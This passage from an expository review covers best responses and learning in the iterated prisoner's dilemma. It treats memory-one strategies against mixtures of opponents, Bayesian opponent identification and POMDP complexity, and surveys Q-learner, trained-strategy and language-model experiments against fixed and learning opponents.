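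Tit-for-tat is the best deterministic memory-one reply, but it scores only about 0.001 more than always defect. Wang and Lin found that the randomising reply (1, 0.9, 0, 0.1) does better than both. The last row gives the upper limit, the score of a learner that could tell the opponents apart. It would always cooperate with the reciprocator and always defect against the pushover, for an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2.

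### Why randomising helps a learner with a short memory

Against one opponent, the learner's payoff only rises or only falls as one of its probabilities goes from 0 to 1, so some deterministic reply is always best. Against two opponents, one payoff can rise while the other falls, and their average can peak in between. This happens when the learner varies p4, its chance of cooperating after mutual defection, in the reply (1, 0.9, 0, p4):

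| p4 | Against the reciprocator | Against the pushover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 3.12 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 1.13 | 1.89 |

Glynatsi and Knight prove a general version for any number of memory-one opponents. In the best memory-one reply, each probability is 0, 1 or a value at which the slope of the total payoff is zero. Solving for those values exactly becomes impractical with many opponents, so they search for the best reply numerically.

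The reply (1, 0.9, 0, 0.1) works because the learner rarely changes its move, so its last move roughly indicates which opponent it is facing. It switches between cooperating and defecting only after the opponent defects, and then only with probability 0.1. The reciprocator defects in a third of rounds against a cooperator and five sixths against a defector, while the pushover defects in three quarters and one quarter, respectively. The learner therefore ends up cooperating in 70% of rounds with the reciprocator and 27% with the pushover.

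The record becomes more reliable if the reply changes moves even less often. Lowering both switching probabilities from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average to 2.031, and the average approaches 2.033 as the probabilities shrink towards zero. At exactly zero, the reply becomes Repeat, which keeps its opening move forever and earns 1.875 or 1.900, so this family of replies has no best member.

### Identifying the opponent

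A learner with a longer memory can use Bayes' rule to work out which opponent it probably faces. It starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the reciprocator. After each round, it multiplies the odds by the reciprocator's probability of making the observed move, divided by the pushover's.

| Previous outcome (opponent first) | Reciprocator's chance of cooperating | Pushover's chance of cooperating | Odds multiplied by, if the opponent cooperates | The same, if it defects |
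|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.17 |
| CD | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 2.5 |
| DC | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| DD | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 2.25 |

One defection by the opponent after mutual cooperation cuts the odds that it is the reciprocator from 9 to 1.5, or from 90% to 60% in probability. The opponent's move after DC doesn't help identify its strategy, because both strategies cooperate with probability 0.2 in that case.

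The learner also needs a rule for acting on the odds. Against the reciprocator, always cooperating earns a third of a point more per round than always defecting. Against the pushover, it earns 3.25 points less. If the learner had to commit to one of these strategies, it should cooperate only at odds above 3.25 ÷ ⅓ = 9.75 in favor of the reciprocator. The starting odds of 9 are just below this, so it should begin by defecting.

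Suppose the learner recalculates the odds every round, cooperating whenever they are above 9.75 and defecting otherwise. Both moves keep producing evidence, so the odds eventually stay on the correct side of 9.75 and the learner averages the full 2.2. This strategy is deterministic, so Wang and Lin's conclusion that a tournament may have no deterministic best response applies only when the learner is limited to memory-one strategies.

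Simpler tests achieve much of the gain. In the next table, both opponents open with cooperation. The learner defects throughout the test, counts the opponent's moves from round 2, and then fixes its strategy for the rest of the match.

| Moves counted | The learner then cooperates forever if | Chance of this with the reciprocator | Chance of this with the pushover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
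| 3 | The opponent defected in the last two | 63% | 10% | 2.06 |
| 10 | The opponent cooperated at most four times | 88% | 4% | 2.15 |

Even the test with three counted moves beats every reply in the slow-switching family.

A learner that remembers only a fixed number of rounds, K, can come close to 2.2 but can't reach it. To average 2 against the reciprocator, it must eventually cooperate in practically every round. Every pattern of opponent moves over K rounds then eventually occurs, and the learner has to keep cooperating after all of them. So once it has cooperated K times in a row, it can never stop. But both opponents randomise after every outcome, so any run of moves that leads the learner into permanent cooperation with the reciprocator can also occur with the pushover. When it does, the learner averages 0.75 from then on instead of 4.

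### What probing costs

Defecting during the test loses no points against the pushover, because it is the best response. Against the reciprocator, the eleven rounds of defection in the longer test lower the learner's total score by about 6.4 points compared with cooperating from the start. That is about 0.06 points per round in a match of 100 rounds, and it does not change the average over an infinite match. Defecting also identifies the opponent faster. If the opponent is the reciprocator, the odds in its favour typically rise a hundredfold in about nine rounds of defection, compared with about thirteen of cooperation.

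With some mixtures, the learner risks losing much more by probing. Suppose the opponent is either always cooperate or tit-for-tat. Both cooperate as long as the learner does, so the learner must defect to tell them apart. At γ = 0.9, it can defect in round one, cooperate in round two and see whether the opponent defects in round two. Compared with cooperating throughout, this lowers the learner's discounted total by 0.7 against tit-for-tat but raises it by 18.2 against always cooperate, because the learner can then defect from round three onwards. The probe is worthwhile if the chance of always cooperate is above about 4%.

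If Grim, the strategy (1, 0, 0, 0), replaces tit-for-tat, the same defection ends cooperation for good. At γ = 0.9, it lowers the total against Grim from 30 to 14, so defecting is better only if the chance of facing always cooperate exceeds 44%. With average payoffs, the threshold is 50%. If the chance is 30%, the learner should cooperate forever, earning 3 per round and never finding out which opponent it has. A learner told its opponent in advance would average 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6, which the uninformed learner cannot reach with any amount of memory.

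A learner can also probe too little because it does not plan far enough ahead. *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* tested AIξ, a learner that weights many possible opponents by how well they explain past moves, in several repeated games. AIξ learned the best actions quickly in most cases, but explored too little when defecting already earned a fairly high score. The benefit of a probe comes several rounds later, and the number of possible futures the learner must examine grows exponentially with the number of rounds it looks ahead.

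### Drawing once and drawing every round

A mixture is not equivalent to a single average opponent that cooperates after each outcome with the weighted average of the mixture's probabilities. In the tournament example, those averages are (0.85, 0.53, 0.2, 0.15). They describe an opponent that is redrawn from the reciprocator and the pushover every round, whereas the learner's actual opponent is drawn only once.

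| | Opponent drawn once | Opponent drawn every round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| Always defect | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Highest possible average | 2.20 | 1.97 |

The same replies earn different payoffs against the average opponent than against one drawn at random, and the best response to the average opponent is always to defect. Averaging removes the connection between rounds, because past draws then reveal nothing about future ones.

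Zhu and Lin explain the difference by looking at the value of future play. The strategy drawn before the match affects both the next outcome and how much the learner can earn after it, so multiplying their separate averages generally doesn't give the expected value of the two together. They conclude that the two kinds of opponent need not be equivalent when the opponent's strategies have memory, but they give no numerical example.

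In a repeated game, drawing the opponent's strategy once has been proved equivalent to drawing it again every round when every strategy in the mixture ignores the past. However, the proof also assumes that the learner ignores the past, and the result fails without that assumption. For example, an opponent might toss a fair coin to choose between always cooperating and always defecting. If it tosses once, a tit-for-tat learner averages either 3 or 1 per round, or 2 overall. If it tosses every round, the same learner averages 2.25. Always defecting is the best response in both cases and averages 3.

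### A problem with a hidden state

To find the best response to a mixture, Zhu and Lin treat the match as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the learner sees only part of the state. It sees the last K rounds, where K is the longest memory of any strategy in the mixture, but not the strategy the opponent drew, which never changes during the match.

The learner can replace the hidden part with its current probability for each strategy. In the tournament example, one number is enough: w, the probability that the opponent is the reciprocator. Bellman's equation becomes

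V(s, w) = max over a of [ w r₁(s, a) + (1 − w) r₂(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a, w) V(s′, w′) ]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the expected payoffs against the reciprocator and the pushover, and w′ is the probability after the learner has updated it using the opponent's move. The sum covers the possible next outcomes. The learner's move affects both the opponent's next move and what the learner finds out. The equation already includes the value of this information, so the learner needs no separate rule for when to probe.

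With a single opponent, the learner had to solve for four values, one for each outcome. Now it needs a value for every combination of an outcome and a probability w, which is harder because w can take infinitely many values as the match goes on.

### How hard the problem is

Zhu and Lin prove that finding a best response to a mixture is as hard as solving contextual Markov decision processes, in which one of several decision problems is drawn at random at the start and the decision-maker doesn't know which. They prove this by converting each problem into the other. A mixture is already a contextual problem, with the opponent's strategy as the context. For the other direction, they take any contextual problem and build a game with several environmental states in which the opponent's choice of strategy reproduces it.

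Earlier work proved that solving infinite-horizon POMDPs optimally is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it in every case. Contextual problems are a special case of POMDPs and could be easier, but Zhu and Lin rely on what they call a common conjecture that they are not significantly easier. If the conjecture is true, there may be no algorithm that can find a best response to every mixture, even when the opponent chooses among just a few strategies with short memories. In their 2026 summary, they call the problem "possibly even not computable".

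The two-way proof also concerns games in general, and it does not show that mixtures in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with its two moves and four outcomes, include any of the hard cases. With discounting, a learner can always find a nearly optimal reply by planning a limited number of rounds ahead. At γ = 0.9, everything after the first 100 rounds is worth less than 0.002 points in total. For a mixture of memory-one strategies, the evidence from those rounds reduces to eight counts, which record how often the opponent cooperated and defected after each outcome. So the number of situations the learner must consider grows much more slowly than the number of possible histories.

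Researchers are still working out how hard related problems are. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) studies problems with a limited number of rounds and several possible environments, where an adversary chooses the worst environment for the decision-maker. Earlier work had established complexity results for only two classes of these problems, far less than is known for a single environment. An opponent drawn from a known mixture poses a different problem, because the learner maximises its average payoff over the possible opponents.

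### Pairs of random opponents

Glynatsi and Knight measured how much a longer memory helps against two opponents. They generated 152 random pairs of memory-one opponents and searched for the best memory-one reply to each pair. They then searched for the best version of a strategy called Gambler, whose probability of cooperating depends on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last move and its own last move. Gambler has 17 probabilities to set, including one for the opening move. They simulated each 500-round match 200 times.

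Gambler never scored lower than the best memory-one reply and often scored higher. In theory it should never score lower, because it can ignore the two opening moves and play any memory-one strategy. Its higher scores show that even two old moves can carry useful information about the opponent. The experiment probably understates the value of memory, since two moves are weak evidence and a numerical search over 17 probabilities may miss the best setting.

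In a separate set of 1,000 random pairs, Glynatsi and Knight checked whether the best memory-one replies were extortionate, and found that some resembled extortion but many did not. They measured the squared distance between each reply's probabilities and those of the nearest strategy that follows the extortion equations. The median was 0.17, but the 5% of replies farthest from extortion had squared distances above 1.05.

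### Strategies trained against large pools

In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies against more than 170 opponents from a public software library. Most of the training used an evolutionary algorithm, which kept the ten highest-scoring of 40 candidates in each generation and varied them to produce new ones. They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds per match and repeated it 50,000 times.

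Trained strategies took the top eleven places. These are some of the scores per round:

| Strategy | What it remembers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Trained lookup table | Opponent's first two moves, both players' last two | 2.955 |
| Trained Gambler | The same | 2.938 |
| Trained Gambler, shorter memory | Opponent's first move, both players' last move | 2.912 |
| Trained memory-one strategy | The last round | 2.901 |
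| Desired Belief Strategy, designed by people | A model of the opponent that it builds during play | 2.857 |

The trained memory-one strategy was (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12), which has the same pattern as the randomising reply in Wang and Lin's tournament. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, always defects again after exploiting the opponent, and randomises after the other two outcomes. When Harper and colleagues trained a deterministic memory-one strategy instead, they got Grim.

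Adding the opponent's first move to the trained memory-one strategy raised its score by only 0.011, but lookup tables that used opening moves generally outperformed those that did not. A strategy that remembers an opening move for the whole match can use it to tell opponents apart even when the last few rounds look alike.

The best strategies were never the first to defect, and they quickly learned to retaliate against weaker opponents. They won few individual matches. The top scorer beat an average of 48 of its 175 opponents. The strategy of always defecting beat about 162 but did not come near the top in points.

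The ranking changed when each move had a 5% chance of being flipped. The Desired Belief Strategy, which was designed to distinguish accidental defections from deliberate ones, came first with a score of 2.573. Two strategies trained with errors followed, at 2.534 and 2.515. The best lookup table from the error-free tournament did not make the top fifteen, probably because it relies on a few remembered moves, which errors make less reliable as evidence.

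These scores show how well the strategies did against a pool that largely matched their training opponents, not how well they would do against new ones. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) examined this difference in a three-round prisoner's dilemma. The best response to a population, which was roughly to cooperate until the other player defected, scored highest on average with the partners it had trained with but was not the most robust strategy with new ones.

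In *Understanding responses to environments for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Glynatsi (2020) first found the best fixed sequence of moves against each of 192 opponents, then trained recurrent neural networks to predict the moves in those sequences. These networks carry information from one round to the next, so they can draw on the whole match. The networks produced 24 new strategies, which won standard tournaments.

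### Sequence models that identify their opponents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks against a continuous range of opponents instead of a fixed list. Each opponent was a memory-one strategy whose five probabilities, including one for the opening move, were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Matches lasted 100 rounds with payoffs of T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The networks received no label for the opponent and had to infer its strategy from play.

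The researchers then tested the trained networks against specific fixed strategies. Within a single match, the networks quickly moved towards the best response, even though their parameters no longer changed. This is called in-context learning. The network adapts using what it has observed so far, much as the Bayesian learner updates its odds.

The ability to adapt also made the networks exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze one network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one by steering its adaptation towards cooperation on unequal terms. When two networks trained to extort played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation.

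In the main experiment, each network played half its matches against random memory-one opponents and half against another learning network. The learning networks ended up cooperating with each other, but they ended up defecting if they trained without the random opponents or were given the opponent's identity at the start of each match. Weis and colleagues conclude that having to identify the opponent was critical to cooperation. The results were less stable with A2C, a standard training method and one of the two they used. In the stage where two extorting networks met, some A2C runs moved towards cooperation and later collapsed into mutual defection.

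Language models may do something similar without training on this task. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter model play against five types of fixed opponent. The prompt named neither the game nor the opponent's type. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers estimated the weight the model gave to each type and how likely it was to defect. In one match against always cooperate, the model had settled on the correct type by round 14, and its probability of defecting then rose sharply towards the best response, always defecting.

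## What learning algorithms reach in practice

A Q-learner can find the best response to a randomising memory-one opponent without knowing q, but it needs a state that records the right moves, a high enough discount factor, enough exploration and a small enough learning rate. Many experiments lack at least one of these, and their learners earn less than the best response would.

### When Q-learning finds the best response

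Against a fixed strategy, Q-learning's estimates converge to the solution of Bellman's equation if the learner tries both moves in every state infinitely often, as Ueda notes. The learning rate must also shrink suitably, for example by being set to 1/n at the nth update of an estimate. The learner then plays a deterministic best response by choosing the move with the higher estimate in each state. Wang and Lin proved that such a response always exists.

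An opponent that randomises in every state helps meet the first condition. If q = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1) and the learner has ε = 0.1, then after any outcome the opponent makes each move with probability at least 0.1 and the learner makes each move with probability at least 0.05. Every outcome therefore has at least a 0.5% chance in each round, and the learner updates each of its eight estimates at least once per 4,000 rounds on average.

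Against Grim, (1, 0, 0, 0), by contrast, the learner can't improve its estimates for mutual cooperation after its first defection unless the match restarts. An exploring learner can still reach all four outcomes against exact tit-for-tat, even though that opponent never randomises, because it cooperates again after the learner cooperates once.

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested Q-learners with different history lengths and exploration schedules against a fixed tit-for-tat opponent. Some learners stored their estimates in tables and others used recurrent neural networks. All learned to play optimally.

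### A state that hides the benefit of cooperating

A learner with no state keeps two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. After either move it adds the same discounted future value, so the estimates can differ only by the immediate payoff. If the opponent cooperates with probability x, defecting immediately earns 1 + x more than cooperating, so once its estimates settle, the learner always defects, whatever its discount factor. Against tit-for-tat with 10% errors, it averages 1.4 per round, compared with 2.7 for always cooperating.

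A long memory doesn't solve this problem if it leaves out relevant moves. *Mixed Memory Q-Learner* (Dollbo, 2021), a student thesis from the University of Gothenburg, tested Q-learners whose state contained the opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 moves but none of their own. The learning rate was 0.5, the discount factor was 0.95, and exploration started at ε = 0.1 and stopped for the last third of each match. The learners played nine fixed strategies and a copy of themselves, first in matches of 200 rounds and then 2,000.

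The table gives the learner's average payoff per round against six of the fixed opponents, next to the long-run payoff of the best response.

| Opponent | Best response | Memory 1, 200 rounds | Memory 10, 200 rounds | Memory 1, 2,000 rounds | Memory 10, 2,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 4.77 | 4.75 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Fair coin | 3 | 2.00 | 1.57 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
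| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 2.22 | 2.83 | 1.87 | 2.76 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 4 | 2.98 | 3.08 | 2.91 | 3.06 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 2.35 | 1.77 | 2.85 | 2.00 |

More practice made the learners worse against tit-for-tat. In a further test, where they kept their estimates through five matches of 200 rounds, the learner with a memory of 1 averaged only 1.16 against tit-for-tat. It cooperated in 8% of its rounds in that tournament.

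The choice of state explains the lack of cooperation better than Q-learning's pull towards the high immediate reward for defecting, to which Dollbo attributes it. Both players move at the same time, so the learner's move can't affect the opponent's move in the same round. If the state lists only the opponent's moves, the learner's move therefore doesn't change the probabilities of the next state. Like a learner with no state, it settles on estimates that favour defection against every opponent, however many moves it remembers.

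The learner with a memory of 10 did better against tit-for-tat, probably because it had learned less. It has 1,024 possible states, more than the number of rounds in a short match. All its estimates start at zero and no payoff is negative, so the first move it tries in a state looks at least as good as the other until it explores. Against the fair coin it averaged 1.57, close to the 1.5 that always cooperating earns. It apparently cooperated in most unfamiliar states, which happens to be right against tit-for-tat but wrong against a coin.

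Dollbo also built a learner that switched between the three memory lengths during play. It finished seventh of ten, the same rank each single-memory learner got in its own tournament. Adding the learner's own last move to the state would address the problem more directly, since the four possible outcomes of the previous round are enough information for a best response to any memory-one opponent.

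### A low discount factor

Q-learning maximises the discounted payoff, so a learner can estimate every value correctly and still earn a low average payoff. Against the reactive opponent (0.9, 0.1), for example, a learner with correct values averages 1.4 per round at γ = 0.3, 2.45 at γ = 0.6 and 2.7 at γ = 0.9.

Raising γ slows learning. In an error bound that Meylahn and Schäfer use, the term for the starting error is multiplied by 1 − α(1 − γ) each round. With α = 0.1, that term halves in about 69 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 693 rounds at γ = 0.99. The estimates also fluctuate more as γ approaches 1, which is one reason Meylahn and Schäfer kept γ at or below 0.85 in their main simulations.

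### Exploration that never stops

A learner with a constant ε of 0.1 makes the move it considers worse in 5% of rounds. How much this lowers its average payoff depends on how the opponent responds to an accidental defection. Against (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), a learner that otherwise always cooperates averages 1.94 instead of 2.00. Against (1, 0, 0, 0), it defects by chance after about 20 rounds, and the opponent never cooperates again. From then on, it can do no better than defect in 95% of rounds, which gives an average of 0.95 instead of 3.

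Q-learning's update uses the higher of the two estimates in the next state, as if the learner would always make the better move from then on. It therefore ignores future exploratory moves, and the strategy it learns is best for a player that has stopped exploring.

Reducing exploration over time removes the payoff loss it causes, but too little exploration at the start can leave the learner with whatever strategy its initial estimates favoured. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* reports a strong example, although with two learners and in a game where cooperating always gives a higher payoff in a single round. When exploration started at ε = 1, both learners learned to always cooperate in all 1,000 trials, whatever their initial estimates. When it started at 0.02 and the initial estimates favoured win-stay lose-shift, both learned that strategy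 in 999 trials.

### Two moves of nearly equal value

Chance can reverse the order of two close estimates, as it did against the equaliser. The same can happen against (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), where tit-for-tat is the best response at γ = 0.9. After CD, when only the learner defected, cooperating is worth 0.17 more than defecting (19.26 versus 19.09).

Suppose the learner's other estimates are accurate and it cooperates in this state. The opponent cooperates half the time. If it cooperates, the learner earns 3 and moves to a state worth 22.33, so the update pulls the learner's estimate towards 3 + 0.9 × 22.33 = 23.10. If the opponent defects, the learner earns 0 and moves to a state worth 17.14, so the update pulls the estimate towards 0.9 × 17.14 = 15.43. With α = 0.1, a single round moves the estimate up or down by about 0.38, more than twice the gap.

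With a constant learning rate, these fluctuations never stop. Under a normal approximation, the learner ranks the two moves in the wrong order about 44% of the time at α = 0.1 and about 6% of the time at α = 0.001. While the order is wrong, the learner plays (1, 0, 0, 0) instead of tit-for-tat and eventually always defects. If the mistake lasted, the payoff pair would fall from (1.87, 1.87) to (1.67, 0.83).

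Meylahn and Schäfer adapt a general bound on the errors of Q-learning with a constant learning rate. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 1 − γ, the chance that the largest error after K rounds is at least x is no more than

(1/x) [ (1 − α(1 − γ))^K + (32γ/(1 − γ)) √(α/(2 − α)) ]

The first term vanishes as the match goes on, but the second remains unless α shrinks. The order is certain to be right only if every error is smaller than half the smallest gap, which is 0.0035 on this scale for the example opponent. The bound guarantees a positive chance of errors that small only if α is below about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. Researchers typically use values of α more than a billion times higher, so the bound can't explain why their learners often succeed.

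### Language models against fixed opponents

Researchers have also used language models as the learner. Most of these models receive a prompt that describes the game and the earlier rounds. Their weights don't change during play, so they can adapt only by using the history in the prompt.

| Agent | Training on this game before the match | What changes during the match |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | Usually none | Its estimates, after every round |
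| Prompted language model | None by the researchers | Its prompt |
| Language model fine-tuned on the game | Rewards change its weights | Its prompt |

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, in ten-round matches. Each opponent always cooperated, always defected, or defected at random with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Payoffs were years in prison, so lower was better. Each player got 1 year if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 5.

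None of these opponents reacts to the model, so always defecting is the best response to all of them. Against the opponent that defects 30% of the time, the model averages 2.2 years in prison per round if it cooperates and 0.9 if it defects. Against the one that defects 70% of the time, the averages are 3.8 and 2.1 years.

The unmodified model was close to the best response in several situations. At the median, it never cooperated with the constant defector and always defected after a random opponent defected. It also never returned to cooperation when a random opponent cooperated after defecting. Ong and colleagues then altered the model's internal activity to make it more agreeable. Its median cooperation rate with the constant defector rose to 0.44, and its retaliation rate against random opponents fell from 1.00 to 0.25. They call the increased cooperation after a random opponent's defection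 "forgiveness", although it gains the model nothing against such an opponent.

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) tested Llama2, Llama3 and GPT-3.5 against random opponents with a wide range of defection rates. Llama2 and GPT-3.5 were especially forgiving when the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. With the usual payoffs, cooperating with an opponent that defects 30% of the time earns 1.7 fewer points per round than defecting. Llama3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. It therefore came closest to the best response except against the constant cooperator, where defecting would have gained it the most.

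*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) framed the prisoner's dilemma as a business decision about green production. DeepSeek-R1 defected consistently against every type of opponent, which is the best response to the study's two fixed opponents, always cooperate and always defect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated more overall but adapted strongly to constant defection. The study scored how moral the moves were, so a model could score badly by playing a best response. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) notes that defection can be optimal even in a repeated game, especially against a player known to cooperate every time.

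Newer open-source models can also cooperate too much. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) told models that their opponent would change between rounds and paired them with an agent that had no memory. Cooperation could not influence later rounds, so defecting was the best response. People in comparable experiments cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80%.

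Fine-tuning lets a language model learn from the game's payoffs. Tennant and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Gemma-2-2B with proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded actions more likely. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes the reward as the game payoff plus a weighted score for the morality of the action.

The moral score can change which reply is best. Suppose training subtracts 3 points for each defection. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability x and ignores the learner's moves, defecting then earns 1 + x − 3 = x − 2 more than cooperating. This is negative for every x, so the model should always cooperate. When x = 1/2, always cooperating averages only 1.5 in game payoffs, even though it maximizes the training reward.

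### When the opponent learns too

If the opponent also learns, each player's best response can change before the player has learned it. Suppose the first player starts with tit-for-tat. If the second player is patient, its best response is to always cooperate. The first player's best response to constant cooperation is to always defect, and the second player's best response to that is also to always defect. Each player has responded optimally to the other's current strategy, but both players' payoffs have fallen from 3 points per round to 1.

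Sandholm and Crites saw this difficulty in their 1996 experiments, where all their learners had trouble against other learners. Those with longer histories, lookup tables and longer exploration did best. Dollbo adds that average payoffs per game fell as exploration lasted longer, because exploring broke up runs of cooperation, even though it also reduced long runs of mutual defection.

Meylahn and Schäfer studied two memory-one Q-learners that keep exploring and never lower their learning rates. These learners continually move from one pair of strategies to another, and the time they spend on each pair depends largely on the gap between the values of the two moves. When both players use a strategy that is a best response to itself, a learner leaves it if chance reverses the order of two of its value estimates, which is more likely when the gap is small.

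Take R = 4 with the other payoffs as usual, and ignore exploration for now. If both players always defect, cooperating once costs 1 point, so the gap is 1 in every state. If both play win-stay lose-shift, the smallest gap is

R − T + γ(R − P) = 3γ − 1

The gap for win-stay lose-shift is 1.7 at γ = 0.9, so a learner is harder to move away from it than from always defect. At γ = 0.5 the gap is only 0.5. The gaps for the two strategies are equal at γ = 2/3, well above the 0.33 at which win-stay lose-shift becomes a best response to itself.

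With exploration, Meylahn and Schäfer predict that cooperative strategies dominate if γ is above

2(T + P − R − S) / [(1 − ε)(2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T))]

For R = 4 and ε = 0.1, the limit rises to about 0.85. With the usual payoffs, the limit is above 1, so defection should dominate at every discount factor.

The formula was tested on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten simulations of 200 million rounds for each. It scored about 0.91 to 0.92 on a measure where perfect prediction scores 1 and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. It was better at predicting when mutual defection would take up most rounds (about 0.95) than when mutual cooperation would (0.6 to 0.7). Near and above the limit, the learners often spent time in rounds where only one cooperated.

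Initial estimates can also decide what two learners reach. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse two players that share one table of estimates. Without exploration, both always make the same move when they start from mutual defection. With R = 4 and γ = 0.6, they can move from always defect to win-stay lose-shift in two steps:

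1. Repeated mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting after DD towards 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. If the estimate for cooperating there started at 4, both players eventually switch to cooperation after DD. They still defect after CC, so they now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
2. This cycle pulls the estimate for defecting after CC towards (1 + 0.6 × 4)/(1 − 0.36) = 5.31. If the estimate for cooperating there started at 6, both players switch to cooperation after CC as well, and mutual cooperation continues.

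Neither player defects alone along this path, so neither receives the payoff of 5. Bertrand and colleagues prove that the learners can still reach win-stay lose-shift when they explore, if their initial estimates are suitable and the learning rate is small enough.

### Q-learners compared with people

Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared pairs of Q-learners with pairs of people in twelve versions of the game. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R set to 32, 40 or 48, and γ was 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95. They trained 1,000 pairs of learners for each version and setting, then measured how the learners played once exploration had faded. The data on people came from earlier experiments and 240 new participants.

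In all twelve versions, people cooperated more than learners with the standard settings and a memory of one round, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. The largest difference was at γ = 0.75 and R = 40, where people cooperated in about 60% of rounds and the learners in 0.35%. The learners did not cooperate in more than 60% of rounds in any version, whereas people reached 90%.

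More exploration during training helped only when cooperation was very rewarding. The standard setting gave each entry in the table about 20 purely random visits. With 1,000 visits, the learners cooperated 2 to 4 percentage points more than people at γ = 0.95 and R = 40 or 48. But at γ = 0.9 and R = 40, the extra exploration cut the learners' cooperation from about 40% to 20%. Remembering two or three rounds instead of one had much less effect than changing γ or R.

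People mostly cooperated through tit-for-tat and Grim. The learners more often used win-stay lose-shift or (0, 0, 0, 1), which cooperates only after both players defect. Two players using (0, 0, 0, 1) alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as in the first step of Bertrand's example. This strategy is not a best response to itself. At R = 48, a learner facing a fixed copy of it would average 36.5 by playing the same strategy and 37.5 by always defecting.

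Defecting and cooperating after mutual defection have nearly equal value, which helps explain why the learners missed this improvement. At γ = 0.95 against the fixed copy, defecting there is worth about 756 in total and cooperating about 754. When Kasberger and colleagues kept exploration at 5% or more throughout, the strategy became less common but did not disappear.

The learners also had far more practice than people, who played at most about fifteen matches. Training ended only when neither learner had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. Each learner normally kept the same partner throughout, while people changed partners between matches. When the learners changed partners within larger groups, (0, 0, 0, 1) disappeared and Grim became their main cooperative strategy, but they still cooperated less than people.
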